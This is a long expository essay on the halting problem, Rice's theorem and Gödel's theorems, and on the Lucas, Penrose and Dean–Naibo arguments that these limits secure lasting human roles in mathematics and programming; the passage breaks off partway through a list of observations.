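# The track record of computability arguments for lasting human roles in AI systems

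## The theorems and the argument built on them

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems can be solved by an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure that a machine could carry out. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no single mechanical method settles every question of arithmetic, of logic, or of how computing machines behave. In the early 1950s H. G. Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what a computer program does. Philosophers, mathematicians and programmers have since concluded from these theorems that machines will never do certain work, or that humans must always remain to direct or check them. Some of this thinking is older than the proofs. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer suggested in a Vienna lecture of 1928 that nobody could completely formalise mathematics. AI systems now write programs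 and prove theorems, so many of those conclusions can be compared with what the systems have done.

The theorems about what algorithms cannot do came out of an attempt to mechanise mathematics. In 1921 the German mathematician David Hilbert launched a programme to settle the foundations of mathematics for good, and mechanising mathematics was one part of it, as Vardi recounts in *Solving the Unsolvable* (2011). In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the Entscheidungsproblem (German for "decision problem"), the problem of finding an algorithm that checks whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid (necessarily true). First-order logic is the standard formal language of "and", "not", "for every" and "there is". Mathematicians can state nearly all their theorems in it, so such an algorithm would have gone a long way towards mechanising mathematics.

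In today's usage, a decision problem is a yes-or-no question asked of every member of an infinite class of inputs, such as "is this number prime?" It is decidable if one algorithm gives the right answer on every input in finite time, and undecidable otherwise. Some undecidable problems are semi-decidable, meaning an algorithm confirms every "yes" in finite time but may run forever when the answer is "no".

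### The halting problem

The halting problem asks whether a given program, on a given input, ever stops. Suppose someone offers a program H that solves it. H takes the text of any program p and any input x, and it always prints the correct answer, "halts" or "runs forever", in finite time. Anyone could then write a second program, D, around it:

```
D(p):
    if H(p, p) = "halts" then loop forever
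    otherwise stop
```

Suppose H is a program meant to decide whether any program halts on a given input. We can then build a program D that takes the text of a program, uses H to predict whether that program halts when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it loops forever if H answers "halts" and stops if H answers "runs forever", so H is wrong either way. This argument applies however H works, so every candidate fails on some input and the halting problem is undecidable. It is still semi-decidable, because we can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, gave the proof for a closely related problem, whether a machine goes on printing digits forever. The halting version became standard in the 1950s.

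For every checker there is a program that it gets wrong, but no single program is one that every checker gets wrong. Any given program and input either halts or doesn't, so either a checker that always prints "halts" or one that always prints "runs forever" has the right answer. A better checker than H may be right about D, but it will be wrong about its own version of D. A proof by program size in Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* quantifies this limit by showing that no program substantially shorter than N bits can settle halting for all programs of up to N bits.

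### Rice's theorem

A semantic property is a property of what a program computes, such as printing 0 on every input. Containing the word *while* is not a semantic property, because it depends only on how the program's text is written, and any text editor can check it. By Rice's theorem, every semantic property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable over all programs.

The proof turns a checker for any such property into a checker for halting. Pick a semantic property P. Consider a program E that never halts on any input, and suppose that E lacks P (if E has P, run the argument on the property of lacking P). Since some programs have P, choose one and call it F. Now take any program p and input x whose halting is in question, and write a new program M that does the following on input y:

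1. Run p on x and throw away the result.
2. Run F on y and print what F prints.

If p halts on x, then M gets past its first line and behaves exactly like F, so M has P. If p never halts on x, then M never prints anything and behaves exactly like E, so M lacks P. An algorithm can construct M from p and x, so applying a checker for P to M would determine whether p halts on x. No algorithm can do that for every p and x.

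In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) explained the result as meaning that there is no "effective general method" for getting information from a program about the set of numbers it lists. His next sentence is "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." People who later used the theorem have often quoted the first statement without the second.

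### Gödel's theorems and Church's theorem

Gödel's theorems concern formal systems. A formal system has a language, axioms and rules of inference, and a machine can check whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step follows the rules. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The following statements of the theorems are slightly reworded from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*.

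- First incompleteness theorem: any consistent formal system F that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that its language contains statements which F neither proves nor disproves.
- Second incompleteness theorem: no consistent formal system F that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic proves the consistency of F.
- Church's theorem: first-order logic is undecidable. No algorithm determines, for every formula, whether the formula is provable.

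The "certain amount" of arithmetic is small. Seven axioms about counting, adding and multiplying suffice for the first theorem, and the second needs slightly more. Church's theorem implies that the answer to Hilbert and Ackermann's question is no, because the provable formulae of first-order logic are exactly the valid ones. Turing reached the same answer independently.

Incompleteness is always relative to a system. A statement that F can neither prove nor disprove is provable in some other system, trivially in one that adds it as an axiom, and often in one that mathematicians widely accept. For example, Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that certain sequences of whole numbers always reach zero. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, though his proof remains valid.

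### What the theorems leave open

Each of these results is about a single method applied to an infinite class of cases, so particular cases may still be solvable. For example, suppose a loop runs while two whole numbers x and y are both above zero. On each pass, a user chooses whether the program takes 1 from x and adds 1 to y, or only takes 1 from y. The user can start with numbers of any size and make the choices in any order, so testing cannot cover every possibility. But 2x + y falls by exactly 1 on every pass and cannot fall forever, so the loop always ends. Turing published the general form of this method in 1949, thirteen years after his undecidability proof.

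A program can also search for such arguments automatically, if it is allowed to give up sometimes. Computer scientists call an analyser sound if it is never wrong when it gives an answer other than "don't know", and complete if it never misses a case it is looking for. The halting theorem rules out an analyser that always stops, is never wrong and never abstains. Allowing the analyser to abstain formally removes the obstacle, since one that always answers "don't know" is sound. The practical question is then how often a useful analyser abstains on the programs people give it, and undecidability theorems don't determine that rate. An early working example is an option in Frama-C, a toolkit for analysing C programs. Frama-C's *Verifying the termination of programs with value analysis option -obviously-terminates* (2012) describes the option as sound but not complete, meaning that any program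 it diagnoses as terminating does terminate, but it may fail to answer for other programs that also terminate.

Turing's 1936 paper, which proved the Entscheidungsproblem unsolvable, also describes a machine that finds all the provable formulae of Hilbert's calculus by enumerating proofs one by one. The machine eventually reaches any proof that exists, but it cannot in general report that no proof exists. So despite Church's theorem, a machine can prove any theorem that a human can prove from given axioms. The enumeration may take longer than the age of the universe, but that delay is a separate matter from undecidability.

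Restricting the language can also avoid undecidability. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that arithmetic with addition and no multiplication is decidable, and Alfred Tarski proved the same for the first-order theories of the real numbers and of Euclidean geometry. Programmers can likewise use languages in which every program halts by construction. But Rice pointed out that his theorem still holds when only primitive recursive functions are allowed, whose programs always halt. For these programs, "does this program ever output 7?" is still undecidable.

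Bounding time or memory removes undecidability. Running a program for a million steps shows whether it halts within a million steps. If a program receives no further input and its entire state, including its place in its own instructions, fits in 64 bits, it has 2^64 possible states, about 1.8 × 10^19. Each state determines the next, so the program will loop forever if it returns to an earlier state. If it has run for 2^64 steps without halting, it must have returned to one, so running it for that many steps shows whether it ever halts. This takes about 585 years at a billion steps a second, and extra processors hardly shorten it because each step waits for the one before. With a million bits of memory, tiny by modern standards, the number of possible states has about 300,000 digits.

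People sometimes correctly reply to computability arguments that real computers are finite, so the theorems do not apply to them. But finiteness alone gives almost no help in deciding whether a program stops. The two-variable loop above is easy to decide because there is a reason why it stops, and that reason works just as well for numbers of unlimited size.

### The argument for a lasting human role

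The arguments that run from these theorems to a conclusion about people mostly share one skeleton:

1. The task contains an undecidable problem.
2. So no algorithm does every instance of the task.
3. Humans can do instances that machines cannot.
4. So humans keep a role in the task.

The argument can lead to two different conclusions. A capability claim is that AI can never do some task that humans can do. A human-role claim is that humans must always take part in a task, as solvers, checkers or decision makers. A human role can remain even if the capability claim is false, because a court may insist on a human judge whatever machines can do. And a task that no machine can do leaves no role for people if they cannot do it either, as with answering the halting problem correctly for all programs.

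Step 2 follows from step 1 by the definition of "undecidable". The argument is weaker in application, because step 1 has to be true of the task people face in practice. Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, applies Rice's theorem to automated content moderation, code review and the verification of "aligned" behaviour in AI systems, and concludes that their guarantees "can never be total". This is right for a tool that must judge arbitrary programs. But a moderation system judges posts, not programs, so Rice's theorem doesn't directly apply to it. A proof about one particular program can also be total. Even where a task includes every possible program, the hard ones may never arise in practice. Vardi observes that most real programs that terminate do so for rather simple reasons, because programmers almost never think up programs that terminate for deep ones.

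Step 3, that humans can do instances which machines cannot, is an added premise, since no theorem above mentions humans. Read literally, it is also false. For any single instance or finite list of instances, some program prints the right answers from a table, even if nobody yet knows what to write in the table. For the argument to work, the premise has to mean that humans can reliably handle some infinite class of cases which no algorithm handles. That is a very strong claim about human minds and needs its own evidence. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses any machine, but he accepted that the incompleteness theorems are consistent with the mind being a machine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The usual reply to the premise is the symmetry objection, that a limit on all algorithms gives humans no advantage unless somebody shows that humans escape it. A few authors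 assume this escape by treating the human as an oracle, which in computability theory means an outside source of answers that a machine may be unable to find itself.

The premise is easy to adopt without noticing. Turing wrote that any given number of digits of an uncomputable sequence might be calculable, "but not by a uniform process", and that at some point "an essentially new method is necessary" to get more. He did not specify who or what would find the new method, but a reader in 1936 would naturally have pictured a mathematician. VoegelinView's *The Halting Problem* turns that assumption into a conclusion, using the halting problem and Gödel's theorem to support "an irreducible role for insight and intuition". An online encyclopedia entry, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, credits Gödel with showing that "deduction from axioms cannot be all there is to mathematical understanding".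 Not all popular writing goes this far. *This tiny piece of math prevents perfect coding agents*, a Substack post by hisohan, uses Rice's theorem to argue against flawless automated code review, then concedes that "Both humans and AI hit this wall".

### Scoring arguments that gave no dates

Few of the people who argued this way said when anything would happen, so they can't be scored as forecasters. A fairer test is to ask what would have surprised a reader who accepted the argument at the time. Authors' own examples help answer this, since an author who illustrates a limit with a particular task invites readers to expect trouble with that task. Testimony is better evidence. As a new graduate student, Vardi had thought unsolvability seemed "an insurmountable wall". In 2011 Vardi wrote that it was time to give up "our 'unsolvability phobia'", because a method for proving termination had handled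 a large number of real programs and found subtle errors in Microsoft's software. Nobody had refuted the theorem, but an expectation that an expert had attached to it had failed.

We also need to settle what would have counted against the argument. A capability claim is undermined if a machine does the task to the standard the author accepted from humans. It would be unfair to demand that the machine succeed on every conceivable instance while crediting people for succeeding on a few. One impressive demonstration doesn't eliminate a job, so the evidence against a human-role claim has to be that the work regularly gets done without a person in the role the author named. Some statements are compatible with any outcome. The online textbook OpenDSA concludes from the halting problem that, however many programs we learn to handle, some code will remain that "we cannot analyze". This is a theorem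 if "we" means any one fixed method. But if "we" means people and their tools as they improve, no success with any program could count against the statement, since there is always another program, so it should not be counted as either a successful or a failed prediction.

The fact that nobody has built a perfect halting checker confirms the theorem, but it doesn't support the human role that people derived from it, because that outcome was certain from the start. Long periods in which machines failed at a task are also weak evidence, since the failures may have had other causes. A computer in 1970 could not have written a useful program from a plain description, but one could have predicted that failure from slow hardware and crude methods just as well as from Rice's theorem. The argument gains support when machines still fail after those other causes are gone and people do better on the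 same cases.

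## Lucas and Penrose: Gödel's theorem as proof that minds surpass machines

People who hold that humans can solve cases no machine can solve have usually appealed to Gödel's theorem, but the idea is older. Emil Post, an American logician, spent 1920–21 at Princeton looking for a general method of deciding what follows from a set of axioms, and came to believe that none exists. According to Urquhart (2008), in *Emil Post*, he anticipated Gödel, Church and Turing by a decade or more, but did not publish until they had reached the same results. He wrote an account of this early work in 1941, but a journal rejected it as history, and it appeared only in 1965, after his death (Inference, 2018). In it, Post claimed that no machine could capture the whole of logic, because once it was built, people could prove a theorem that it does not.

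Post's *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems* (1944) gave a proof behind this claim. The proof concerns statements of the form "procedure B generates the number n". A machine can list the true ones by running every procedure and recording the output, but no machine can list exactly the false ones. Given any machine that lists only false statements, Post showed how to construct another false statement that it misses. Adding that statement gives a better machine, which misses another. Any mechanical rule for repeating this step is itself a machine that misses some false statement. Post concluded that mathematical thinking "is, and must remain, essentially creative".

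Post's creative step is smaller than the phrase suggests, because a computable function can carry it out. The function takes a description of the machine and returns the statement that the machine misses. But that statement is certain to be false only if everything the machine lists is false, and Post admitted that there is "no general method of telling" whether that is so.

Post also thought that the limits he had found apply to people. De Mol (2013), in *Generating, solving and the mathematics of Homo Sapiens*, uses his papers and letters to show that he took unsolvability to be a fact about human beings that needed continual testing, like a law of nature. In 1937 he told Church that he would bet a thousand dollars to one that people have no definite method of calculation beyond those a machine can follow. In notes appended to the 1941 account, Post rejected the inference that man is not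 a machine. He wrote that it follows only that man cannot construct a machine that does all the thinking he can. He added that a "machine-man" could prove a similar theorem about its own mental acts.

### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas drew the conclusion that Post had refused to draw. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued in five steps:

1. A machine has a definite number of types of operation and of built-in assumptions. We can write these down as the rules and axioms of a formal system F, so that whatever the machine can produce as true is a theorem of F.
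2. If F is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence G, a statement about whole numbers that is true exactly if F does not prove it. F does not prove G.
3. A human who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. So the human can do something that this machine cannot, and the machine is not an adequate model of the human's mind.
5. The same holds for any machine that anyone proposes, so the mind is not a machine.

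For Lucas, a system is a machine if the behaviour of the whole follows from the behaviour of its parts. It may include a randomising device, provided that the device chooses only among permitted operations. Turing (1950) had also counted systems whose workings their builders cannot satisfactorily describe because they built them largely by experiment. Today's neural networks fit Turing's description, and they are also machines by Lucas's definition because they run as programs on ordinary computers.

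An obvious response is to build a second machine with G as an extra axiom. Lucas answered that this machine has a Gödel sentence of its own. One could also add a "Gödelizing operator", which endlessly produces the current system's Gödel sentence and adds it as an axiom. But a finite rule still describes the enlarged machine, so it too has a Gödel sentence. Lucas compared the debate to a game in which the mechanist, who believes that the mind is a machine, first names a particular machine, and the human then finds its weak point.

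Lucas could have argued from the halting problem. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) looked back and conceded that Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies directly to machines, but he thought Gödel's theorem gave him "something more" because it raises questions about truth.

### Knowing that the system is consistent

The argument fails at the third step. Gödel's theorem establishes only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional as well. In 1986 Natarajan Shankar used a computer program to check a complete proof of the first incompleteness theorem, so Gödel's reasoning is within the reach of a machine. To conclude that G is true, the human also has to know that F is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, against an earlier version of the argument, and critics have repeated it ever since.

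People often do know that a familiar system is consistent. Nearly all mathematicians accept that Peano arithmetic is, because its axioms seem plainly true of the whole numbers. But a machine that works in standard set theory can prove the same thing. Lucas needs F to be a system that generates everything a given person could ever establish. Nobody has seen such a system, and Putnam later remarked that its program might be too long and complicated for anyone to understand. Experts have misjudged far shorter systems. Gottlob Frege, Alonzo Church and W. V. Quine each published a system of logic in which other logicians then found a contradiction.

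Lucas replied in later papers that the mechanist has to vouch for the machine's consistency, since an inconsistent machine would be a hopeless model of the mind. But the mechanist's word doesn't enable anyone to see that F is consistent. If a human may accept F's consistency on trust, a machine may equally be given it as an extra axiom, and it will then prove G. Lucas would say that this is a different machine, but by that standard a person who has just accepted a new fact about F is a different reasoner too.

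Lucas also argued that a mind may properly assert its own consistency. Gödel's second theorem rules out a formal proof of consistency inside the system, but Lucas thought it left room for informal reasons. We must assume that we are consistent, he wrote, "if thought is to be possible at all". Perhaps we must, but an assumption we can't do without may still be false, and his argument requires us to know that we are consistent.

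Paul Benacerraf showed in 1967 that Lucas's argument supports only a weaker conclusion, which is that I may be a machine, but if I am, I cannot both know which program I am and know that everything this program proves is true. Geoffrey LaForte, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued along similar lines in 1998, and added that human reasoning is very likely inconsistent. As examples, they cited what they took to be contradictions in the writings of Roger Penrose, the argument's best-known later defender.

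### The symmetry objection

Turing had replied to this line of thought, which he called the "Mathematical Objection" to machine intelligence, more than a decade before Lucas published. *The Mathematical Objection* (Copeland, 2008) collects what he wrote about it. Turing granted that any particular machine has limits, but pointed out that people had merely asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has none. This is the symmetry objection. Gödel's theorem covers every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, so if a person's mathematical output comes from such a system, the theorem covers that person too. Anyone claiming an advantage for humans must first show that humans are not formal systems, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

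C. H. Whiteley illustrated the point in a reply to Lucas, also titled *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), where he called the argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". Consider the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, so he cannot consistently assert it, and it is true. Everyone else can say so, yet nobody infers that everyone else has a superior kind of mind. J. E. Martin and K. H. Engleman defended Lucas by saying that he can still recognise the sentence as true, because he can understand why he cannot consistently assert it. But a machine can similarly prove that G is true if its own system is consistent, and never print G.

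Turing also described human superiority over a given machine as a "petty triumph", since some other machine might do better than the human. Lucas thought this irrelevant, because the mechanist needs a single machine that equals the mind, so it is enough to defeat each candidate in turn. Copeland finds a reply in Turing's letters and papers, and calls it the multi-machine picture. A mind may be equivalent to one machine at one stage of its development and to a different, stronger machine at a later stage. Someone who comes to accept G has moved to a new stage, but this doesn't show that the mind was more than a machine at either stage. One could object that a fixed rule governing the whole development would define a single machine. But minds also change through teaching and experience, which no internal rule determines. AI systems change in the same way when developers retrain them or give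 them new tools.

### Machines that make mistakes

Turing gave another reply in a February 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, quoted in part in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." The theorems limit machines that never give a wrong answer. A machine that sometimes guesses may assert its own Gödel sentence and be right. Human mathematicians guess, make mistakes and correct them, so it's unfair to require machines to be infallible.

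Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that humans might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, but people do not assert everything when they contradict themselves. They withdraw one side of the contradiction when they notice it. Lucas also claimed that a fallible but self-correcting machine would still be subject to Gödel's result.

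The logician Hartley Rogers had proposed a machine that adopts unproved statements as axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas thought that one could "set about doing a Goedel on this system, as on any other", but this is not true in general. Gödel's theorem requires a procedure that lists the system's theorems, and there may be no procedure that lists the statements such a machine keeps for good, because it may later retract any statement it now accepts. Robert Jeroslow studied such systems in 1975 under the name "experimental logics". Some of them settle on a consistent theory that answers every question of arithmetic, though some of the answers will be wrong. None can settle on exactly the truths of arithmetic, and nobody has shown that people can either.

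### Penrose's two arguments

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Lucas had compared one person with one machine, but Penrose considered mathematicians as a community. He argued that because mathematicians can convince one another, any algorithm they follow to find truths must in effect be the same for all of them. If they knew that algorithm and trusted it, they could construct its Gödel sentence and see that the sentence is true, which the algorithm cannot prove. So the algorithm would have to be too complicated or obscure for anyone to recognise as valid. Penrose rejected this possibility because mathematicians build proofs from steps that others can check and find obvious.

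Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) restates the argument in terms of halting. He numbers all the computations that take one number as input, then supposes that a procedure A captures every method humans have for showing that a computation never stops. If A stops when given the pair (q, n), then computation q never stops on input n.

1. Give A the same number twice, as (n, n). Its behaviour now depends on one number only, so it appears somewhere in the numbering, say as computation k.
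2. Give it k. Running A on (k, k) is the same thing as running computation k on input k.
3. If that run stopped, A would have shown that it never stops. So, if A is sound, the run never stops.
4. Anyone who knows that A is sound therefore knows that computation k never stops on input k, and A fails to establish this.

Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound algorithm" to find mathematical truth. They could still use an unsound algorithm, or a sound one that nobody can know to be sound. Penrose dismissed the first possibility because mathematicians can correct their errors, so only their settled, "unassailable" conclusions count. Against the second, he argued that the designers of a learning robot would know its training rules and could derive from them a formal system containing everything the robot would ever firmly accept. But knowing how a system was trained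 does not establish that all its conclusions are true. Engineers know a modern neural network's training procedure and every number inside it, yet they can't tell from these whether its mathematics is reliable.

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a second argument, often called Penrose's new argument, which tries to avoid having to inspect F for consistency:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F proves exactly what I can unassailably establish.
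2. My unassailable conclusions are true, so F is sound.
3. Add the statement "I am F" to F, and call the result F′. Since I am supposing that statement to be true, F′ is sound too.
4. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ does not prove it.
5. But I have just established that this sentence is true if I am F. F′ contains all my reasoning together with the statement that I am F, so it ought to prove the sentence. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

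In a 1995 review, the philosopher David Chalmers located the fault in the second step. The assumption that I know my own unassailable conclusions to be true leads to a contradiction by itself. Let S be the sentence "I will never unassailably establish S". If I establish S, then by the assumption S is true, so I never establish it. That is impossible, so I never establish S. But this is what S states, so I have now established it. This reasoning doesn't use the supposition that I am a machine, so the contradiction gives no reason to reject that supposition.

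Solomon Feferman, a leading logician of the period, found technical errors in Penrose's treatment of Gödel's theorems. He also questioned whether the dispute has much to do with how mathematicians work, since they proceed by trial and error, insight and inspiration rather than by searching mechanically through proofs. This could be true even if a formal system contains every theorem they will ever prove. But it does not set people apart from machines, because programs can also work by trial and error.

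In 2018 Peter Koellner examined the arguments inside formal theories of knowledge and truth. Using results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson, he showed that the natural assumptions about knowledge are consistent with the mind being a machine, and even with the mind knowing that it is a machine, as long as it doesn't know which one, as Benacerraf had suggested. He found that Penrose's new argument also fails once its notion of truth is made precise. Rapaport (2022) observes in *Will AI Succeed?* that no mathematical argument that cognition is beyond computation has been as generally accepted as the proof that the halting problem is uncomputable.

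Penrose noticed that his argument proves more than he wanted. Copeland points to a passage in *Shadows of the Mind* where Penrose concedes that it works equally well against oracle machines, which are computers with a device that answers the halting problem. It also works against computers with a device that answers the halting problem for those machines, and so on. Penrose hoped to find non-computable physics in the brain that would explain mathematical understanding, but if his argument were valid, it would also show that the mind is not a machine with such an oracle. He suggested that the mind might not match any specific oracle machine. Copeland replied that whatever set of problems the mind can solve, one can define an oracle machine that solves them and then apply the argument to that machine. In 1996 Penrose accepted that his argument reaches beyond oracle computation, and called the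 quality of understanding "something very mysterious".

### Gödel's weaker conclusion

According to the philosopher Wilfried Sieg, Gödel claimed as early as 1939 that machines can never replace mathematicians. But in his 1951 Gibbs Lecture, Gödel argued only that the incompleteness theorems establish a disjunction: either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or some problems about equations in whole numbers are absolutely unsolvable. "Absolutely unsolvable" means that no proof the human mind could conceive would settle them.

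Suppose that some machine produces exactly the arithmetical statements that humans could ever prove, where "humans" means idealised mathematicians who have unlimited time and make no lasting errors. Since whatever these humans can prove is true, the machine is consistent. Its Gödel sentence is then true, but the machine doesn't produce it, so no human could ever prove it. No human could disprove it either, because it is true. One can rewrite the sentence as a claim that a certain equation has no whole-number solutions, which gives the unsolvable problem.

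Gödel needed a further premise to conclude that the mind surpasses every machine, namely that the human mind can settle every mathematical question. He shared this optimism with Hilbert and knew that it was separate from his theorem. Copeland quotes a 1972 note in which Gödel accepted that a theorem-proving machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it empirically, although they could not prove that it was equivalent. Penrose dropped the extra premise, writing that human understanding need not be powerful enough to solve every instance of the halting problem.

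If the optimism is wrong, people and machines may share the same limits. If it's right, for every machine there is a problem that it can never solve but idealised mathematicians can. Even this result would not guarantee working mathematicians a role, because the problem could be too hard for them, or nobody might ever want the answer.

### What people expected of machine mathematics

Lucas predicted very little. He wrote that machines could outdo human minds in nearly all respects, and called what they could not answer "a rather niggling, even trivial, question". His argument was therefore compatible with any amount of machine mathematics, provided that no machine answered its own Gödel question. He also wrote that if a very complex device got the answer right, it would no longer be "a machine within the meaning of the act", and its makers would have created a mind. Since no device could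 have refuted him by passing his test, machines' failure to pass it is no evidence for him.

Gödel's statement that machines can never replace mathematicians is a claim about human roles. AI proofs of famous open problems count against it, but they do not settle it while people still choose many of the problems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* says that if Lucas's argument is correct, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans, even in principle.

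Penrose made the strongest claim, that no computation could even simulate the outward effects of conscious understanding. This implies that a computer's behavior should somewhere reveal its lack of understanding. *Shadows of the Mind* gives a chess example in which a wall of pawns guaranteed White a draw that a novice could see. Deep Thought, one of the best chess computers of its day, was playing White, but it captured a rook, opened the wall and lost. In 2017 the Penrose Institute published a similar position as a challenge to computers. These examples show that the programs had blind spots, but they have no connection with Gödel's theorem, because chess is a finite game and an algorithm for playing it perfectly exists.

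Penrose has not withdrawn the argument despite AI's success in mathematics. In interviews as recent as 2025, he said that "artificial intelligence" is the wrong name because intelligence requires consciousness and computers have none. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, uses the Gödelian argument, among others, to conclude that neural networks cannot reach "genuine understanding" at any scale, although an appendix to the preprint argues against the Gödelian argument. Theodor Nenu, by contrast, argues that a chatbot able to teach incompleteness to experts through sustained conversation would show that it understands the subject, and that Lucas and Penrose must have gone wrong somewhere, even if nobody can say where.

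If only understanding counts, no result a machine produces can refute the claim that minds surpass machines, but Gödel's theorem no longer supports that claim. The theorem is about which statements a system can prove, so it doesn't distinguish a mathematician who understands a proof from a program that prints the same proof without understanding it. If machines can produce and check the proofs, their lack of understanding would give people a reason to keep studying mathematics, but it wouldn't make people necessary for proving theorems.

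## Theorem proving: the prediction that major open problems would resist automation

Long before any machine could prove theorems, mathematicians asked what would become of their subject if one could. In the 1921 lecture that introduced the term *Entscheidungsproblem*, the logician Heinrich Behmann said that a general procedure for proving mathematical statements would turn all of mathematics into "one enormous triviality". John von Neumann wrote in 1927 that mathematics as we now understand it would then cease to exist. G. H. Hardy agreed two years later that mathematicians' activities "would come to an end". Neither von Neumann nor Hardy thought that such a procedure existed, and Hardy called its absence "very fortunate". The philosophers Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo quote all three in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* (2025) as forerunners of their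 own argument that major open problems will stay hard for machines.

Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide whether any given statement of first-order logic is provable. Some people have found this kind of result reassuring. Stephen Hawking said in a 2002 lecture that Gödel's theorem had ensured there would always be a job for mathematicians. The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote more cautiously that the theorem makes pure mathematics inexhaustible, because there will always be problems that the existing rules cannot solve.

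Even if Hardy was right that a decision procedure would put mathematicians out of work, it doesn't follow that they are safe without one. A machine that settled most of the questions people ask would have much the same effect as one that settled them all. And an endless supply of problems guarantees jobs only if people are the ones who solve them.

In a 1956 letter to von Neumann, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could find out whether a formula has a proof of a given length. This question is decidable, because there are only finitely many texts of that length to check, but the search might take too long to be practical. If the number of steps grew only in proportion to the length or to its square, he wrote, a machine could replace a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, even though the Entscheidungsproblem is undecidable.

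### Decidable problems that are still out of reach

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years, but none did. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council and wrote that hopes for theorem proving had been "disappointed through the power of the combinatorial explosion". He meant that the number of combinations a program must try grows exponentially. If each step of a proof allows ten possible moves, there are 10^20 sequences of twenty steps, and a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further. Lighthill's report contributed to the first "AI winter", when funding and interest collapsed.

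Michael Rabin gave this a mathematical basis a year later, in an address called "Theoretical Impediments to Artificial Intelligence". He started with Presburger arithmetic, the decidable theory of addition without multiplication. Early computers could not finish running its decision algorithm even on very simple sentences, and Rabin and Michael Fischer proved that a better algorithm would not solve the problem. They showed that there is a constant c > 0 such that any decision algorithm, for every large enough n, needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some sentence of n symbols.

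With this bound, lengthening the sentence by a fixed number of symbols squares the number of steps. If c were 1/10, a sentence of 100 symbols could need 2^1024 steps, or about 10^308. The proof resembles the one for the halting problem. Short sentences about addition can describe very long computations, so a fast method for deciding such sentences could also be used to predict the results of those computations quickly. It would then be possible to build a machine that does the opposite of what the method predicts for it.

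Fischer and Rabin proved a similar bound for the length of proofs. For any reasonable set of axioms for Presburger arithmetic, the shortest proofs of some true sentences are at least doubly exponential in the length of the sentence. They also showed that deciding statements about the real numbers, including those of Euclidean geometry, takes at least exponential time. Even the logic of "and", "or" and "not" seems hard. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin had recently shown that a fast test for whether a formula is true under some assignment of true and false to its variables would give fast solutions to a huge class of search problems. Nobody has found such a test, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

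Rabin concluded that even for rather short sentences, the shortest proof would "very often, perhaps even almost always" be too long to find in practice. His conclusion goes further than the theorem, which implies that some sentences of each length are hard, but not that most are, or that any of the hard ones interest mathematicians. The bound on proof length also applies to people, since nobody can write down a proof of 10^308 symbols. So even if Rabin was right, some questions would stay unanswered, but mathematicians would gain no advantage over machines.

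### Dean and Naibo's basic argument

Half a century later, Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, brought the argument up to date. In the wording of their 2025 summary, slightly simplified, it runs as follows:

1. Discovering proofs is a central goal of mathematics.
2. We can associate this task with a decision problem: given some axioms and a statement, is the statement provable from the axioms?
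3. The computational complexity of that decision problem, taken over all statements, approximates the difficulty of discovering proofs.
4. For a wide range of mathematical theories, the decision problem has high complexity. It is undecidable once the axioms cover ordinary arithmetic, and it is often intractable (too slow to solve in practice) when they cover less.
5. A problem of high complexity is inherently difficult to decide in general on any hardware that we can build and use.
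6. So advances in computing, including AI, will not radically alter the fact that settling significant open questions is inherently difficult.

The fifth step also covers neural networks. They run on chips that do many calculations at once, but each chip does a fixed number, so parallel hardware does not stop the required computation from growing exponentially with the size of the problem.

Dean and Naibo expected open questions to stay hard for computers "for essentially the same reason" that they are hard for people. They did not claim a human advantage, so the symmetry objection doesn't apply to their argument, which is better than Lucas's or Penrose's. But they did write that mathematicians who feared automation would take over their subject could find "solace" in it as long as no machine had proved a significant open question.

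They also saw where it might fail. The fourth step concerns infinitely many statements, and mathematicians care about particular ones. If machines settled enough of those, the argument might come to look obsolete. So they added four observations about what machines had done up to 2025:

- O1: The statements that automated methods have resolved are not what mathematicians would typically regard as significant open questions.
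- O2: This seems to reflect in-principle limits of the methods and of the hardware.
- O3: The successes have mostly come from variants of brute-force search.
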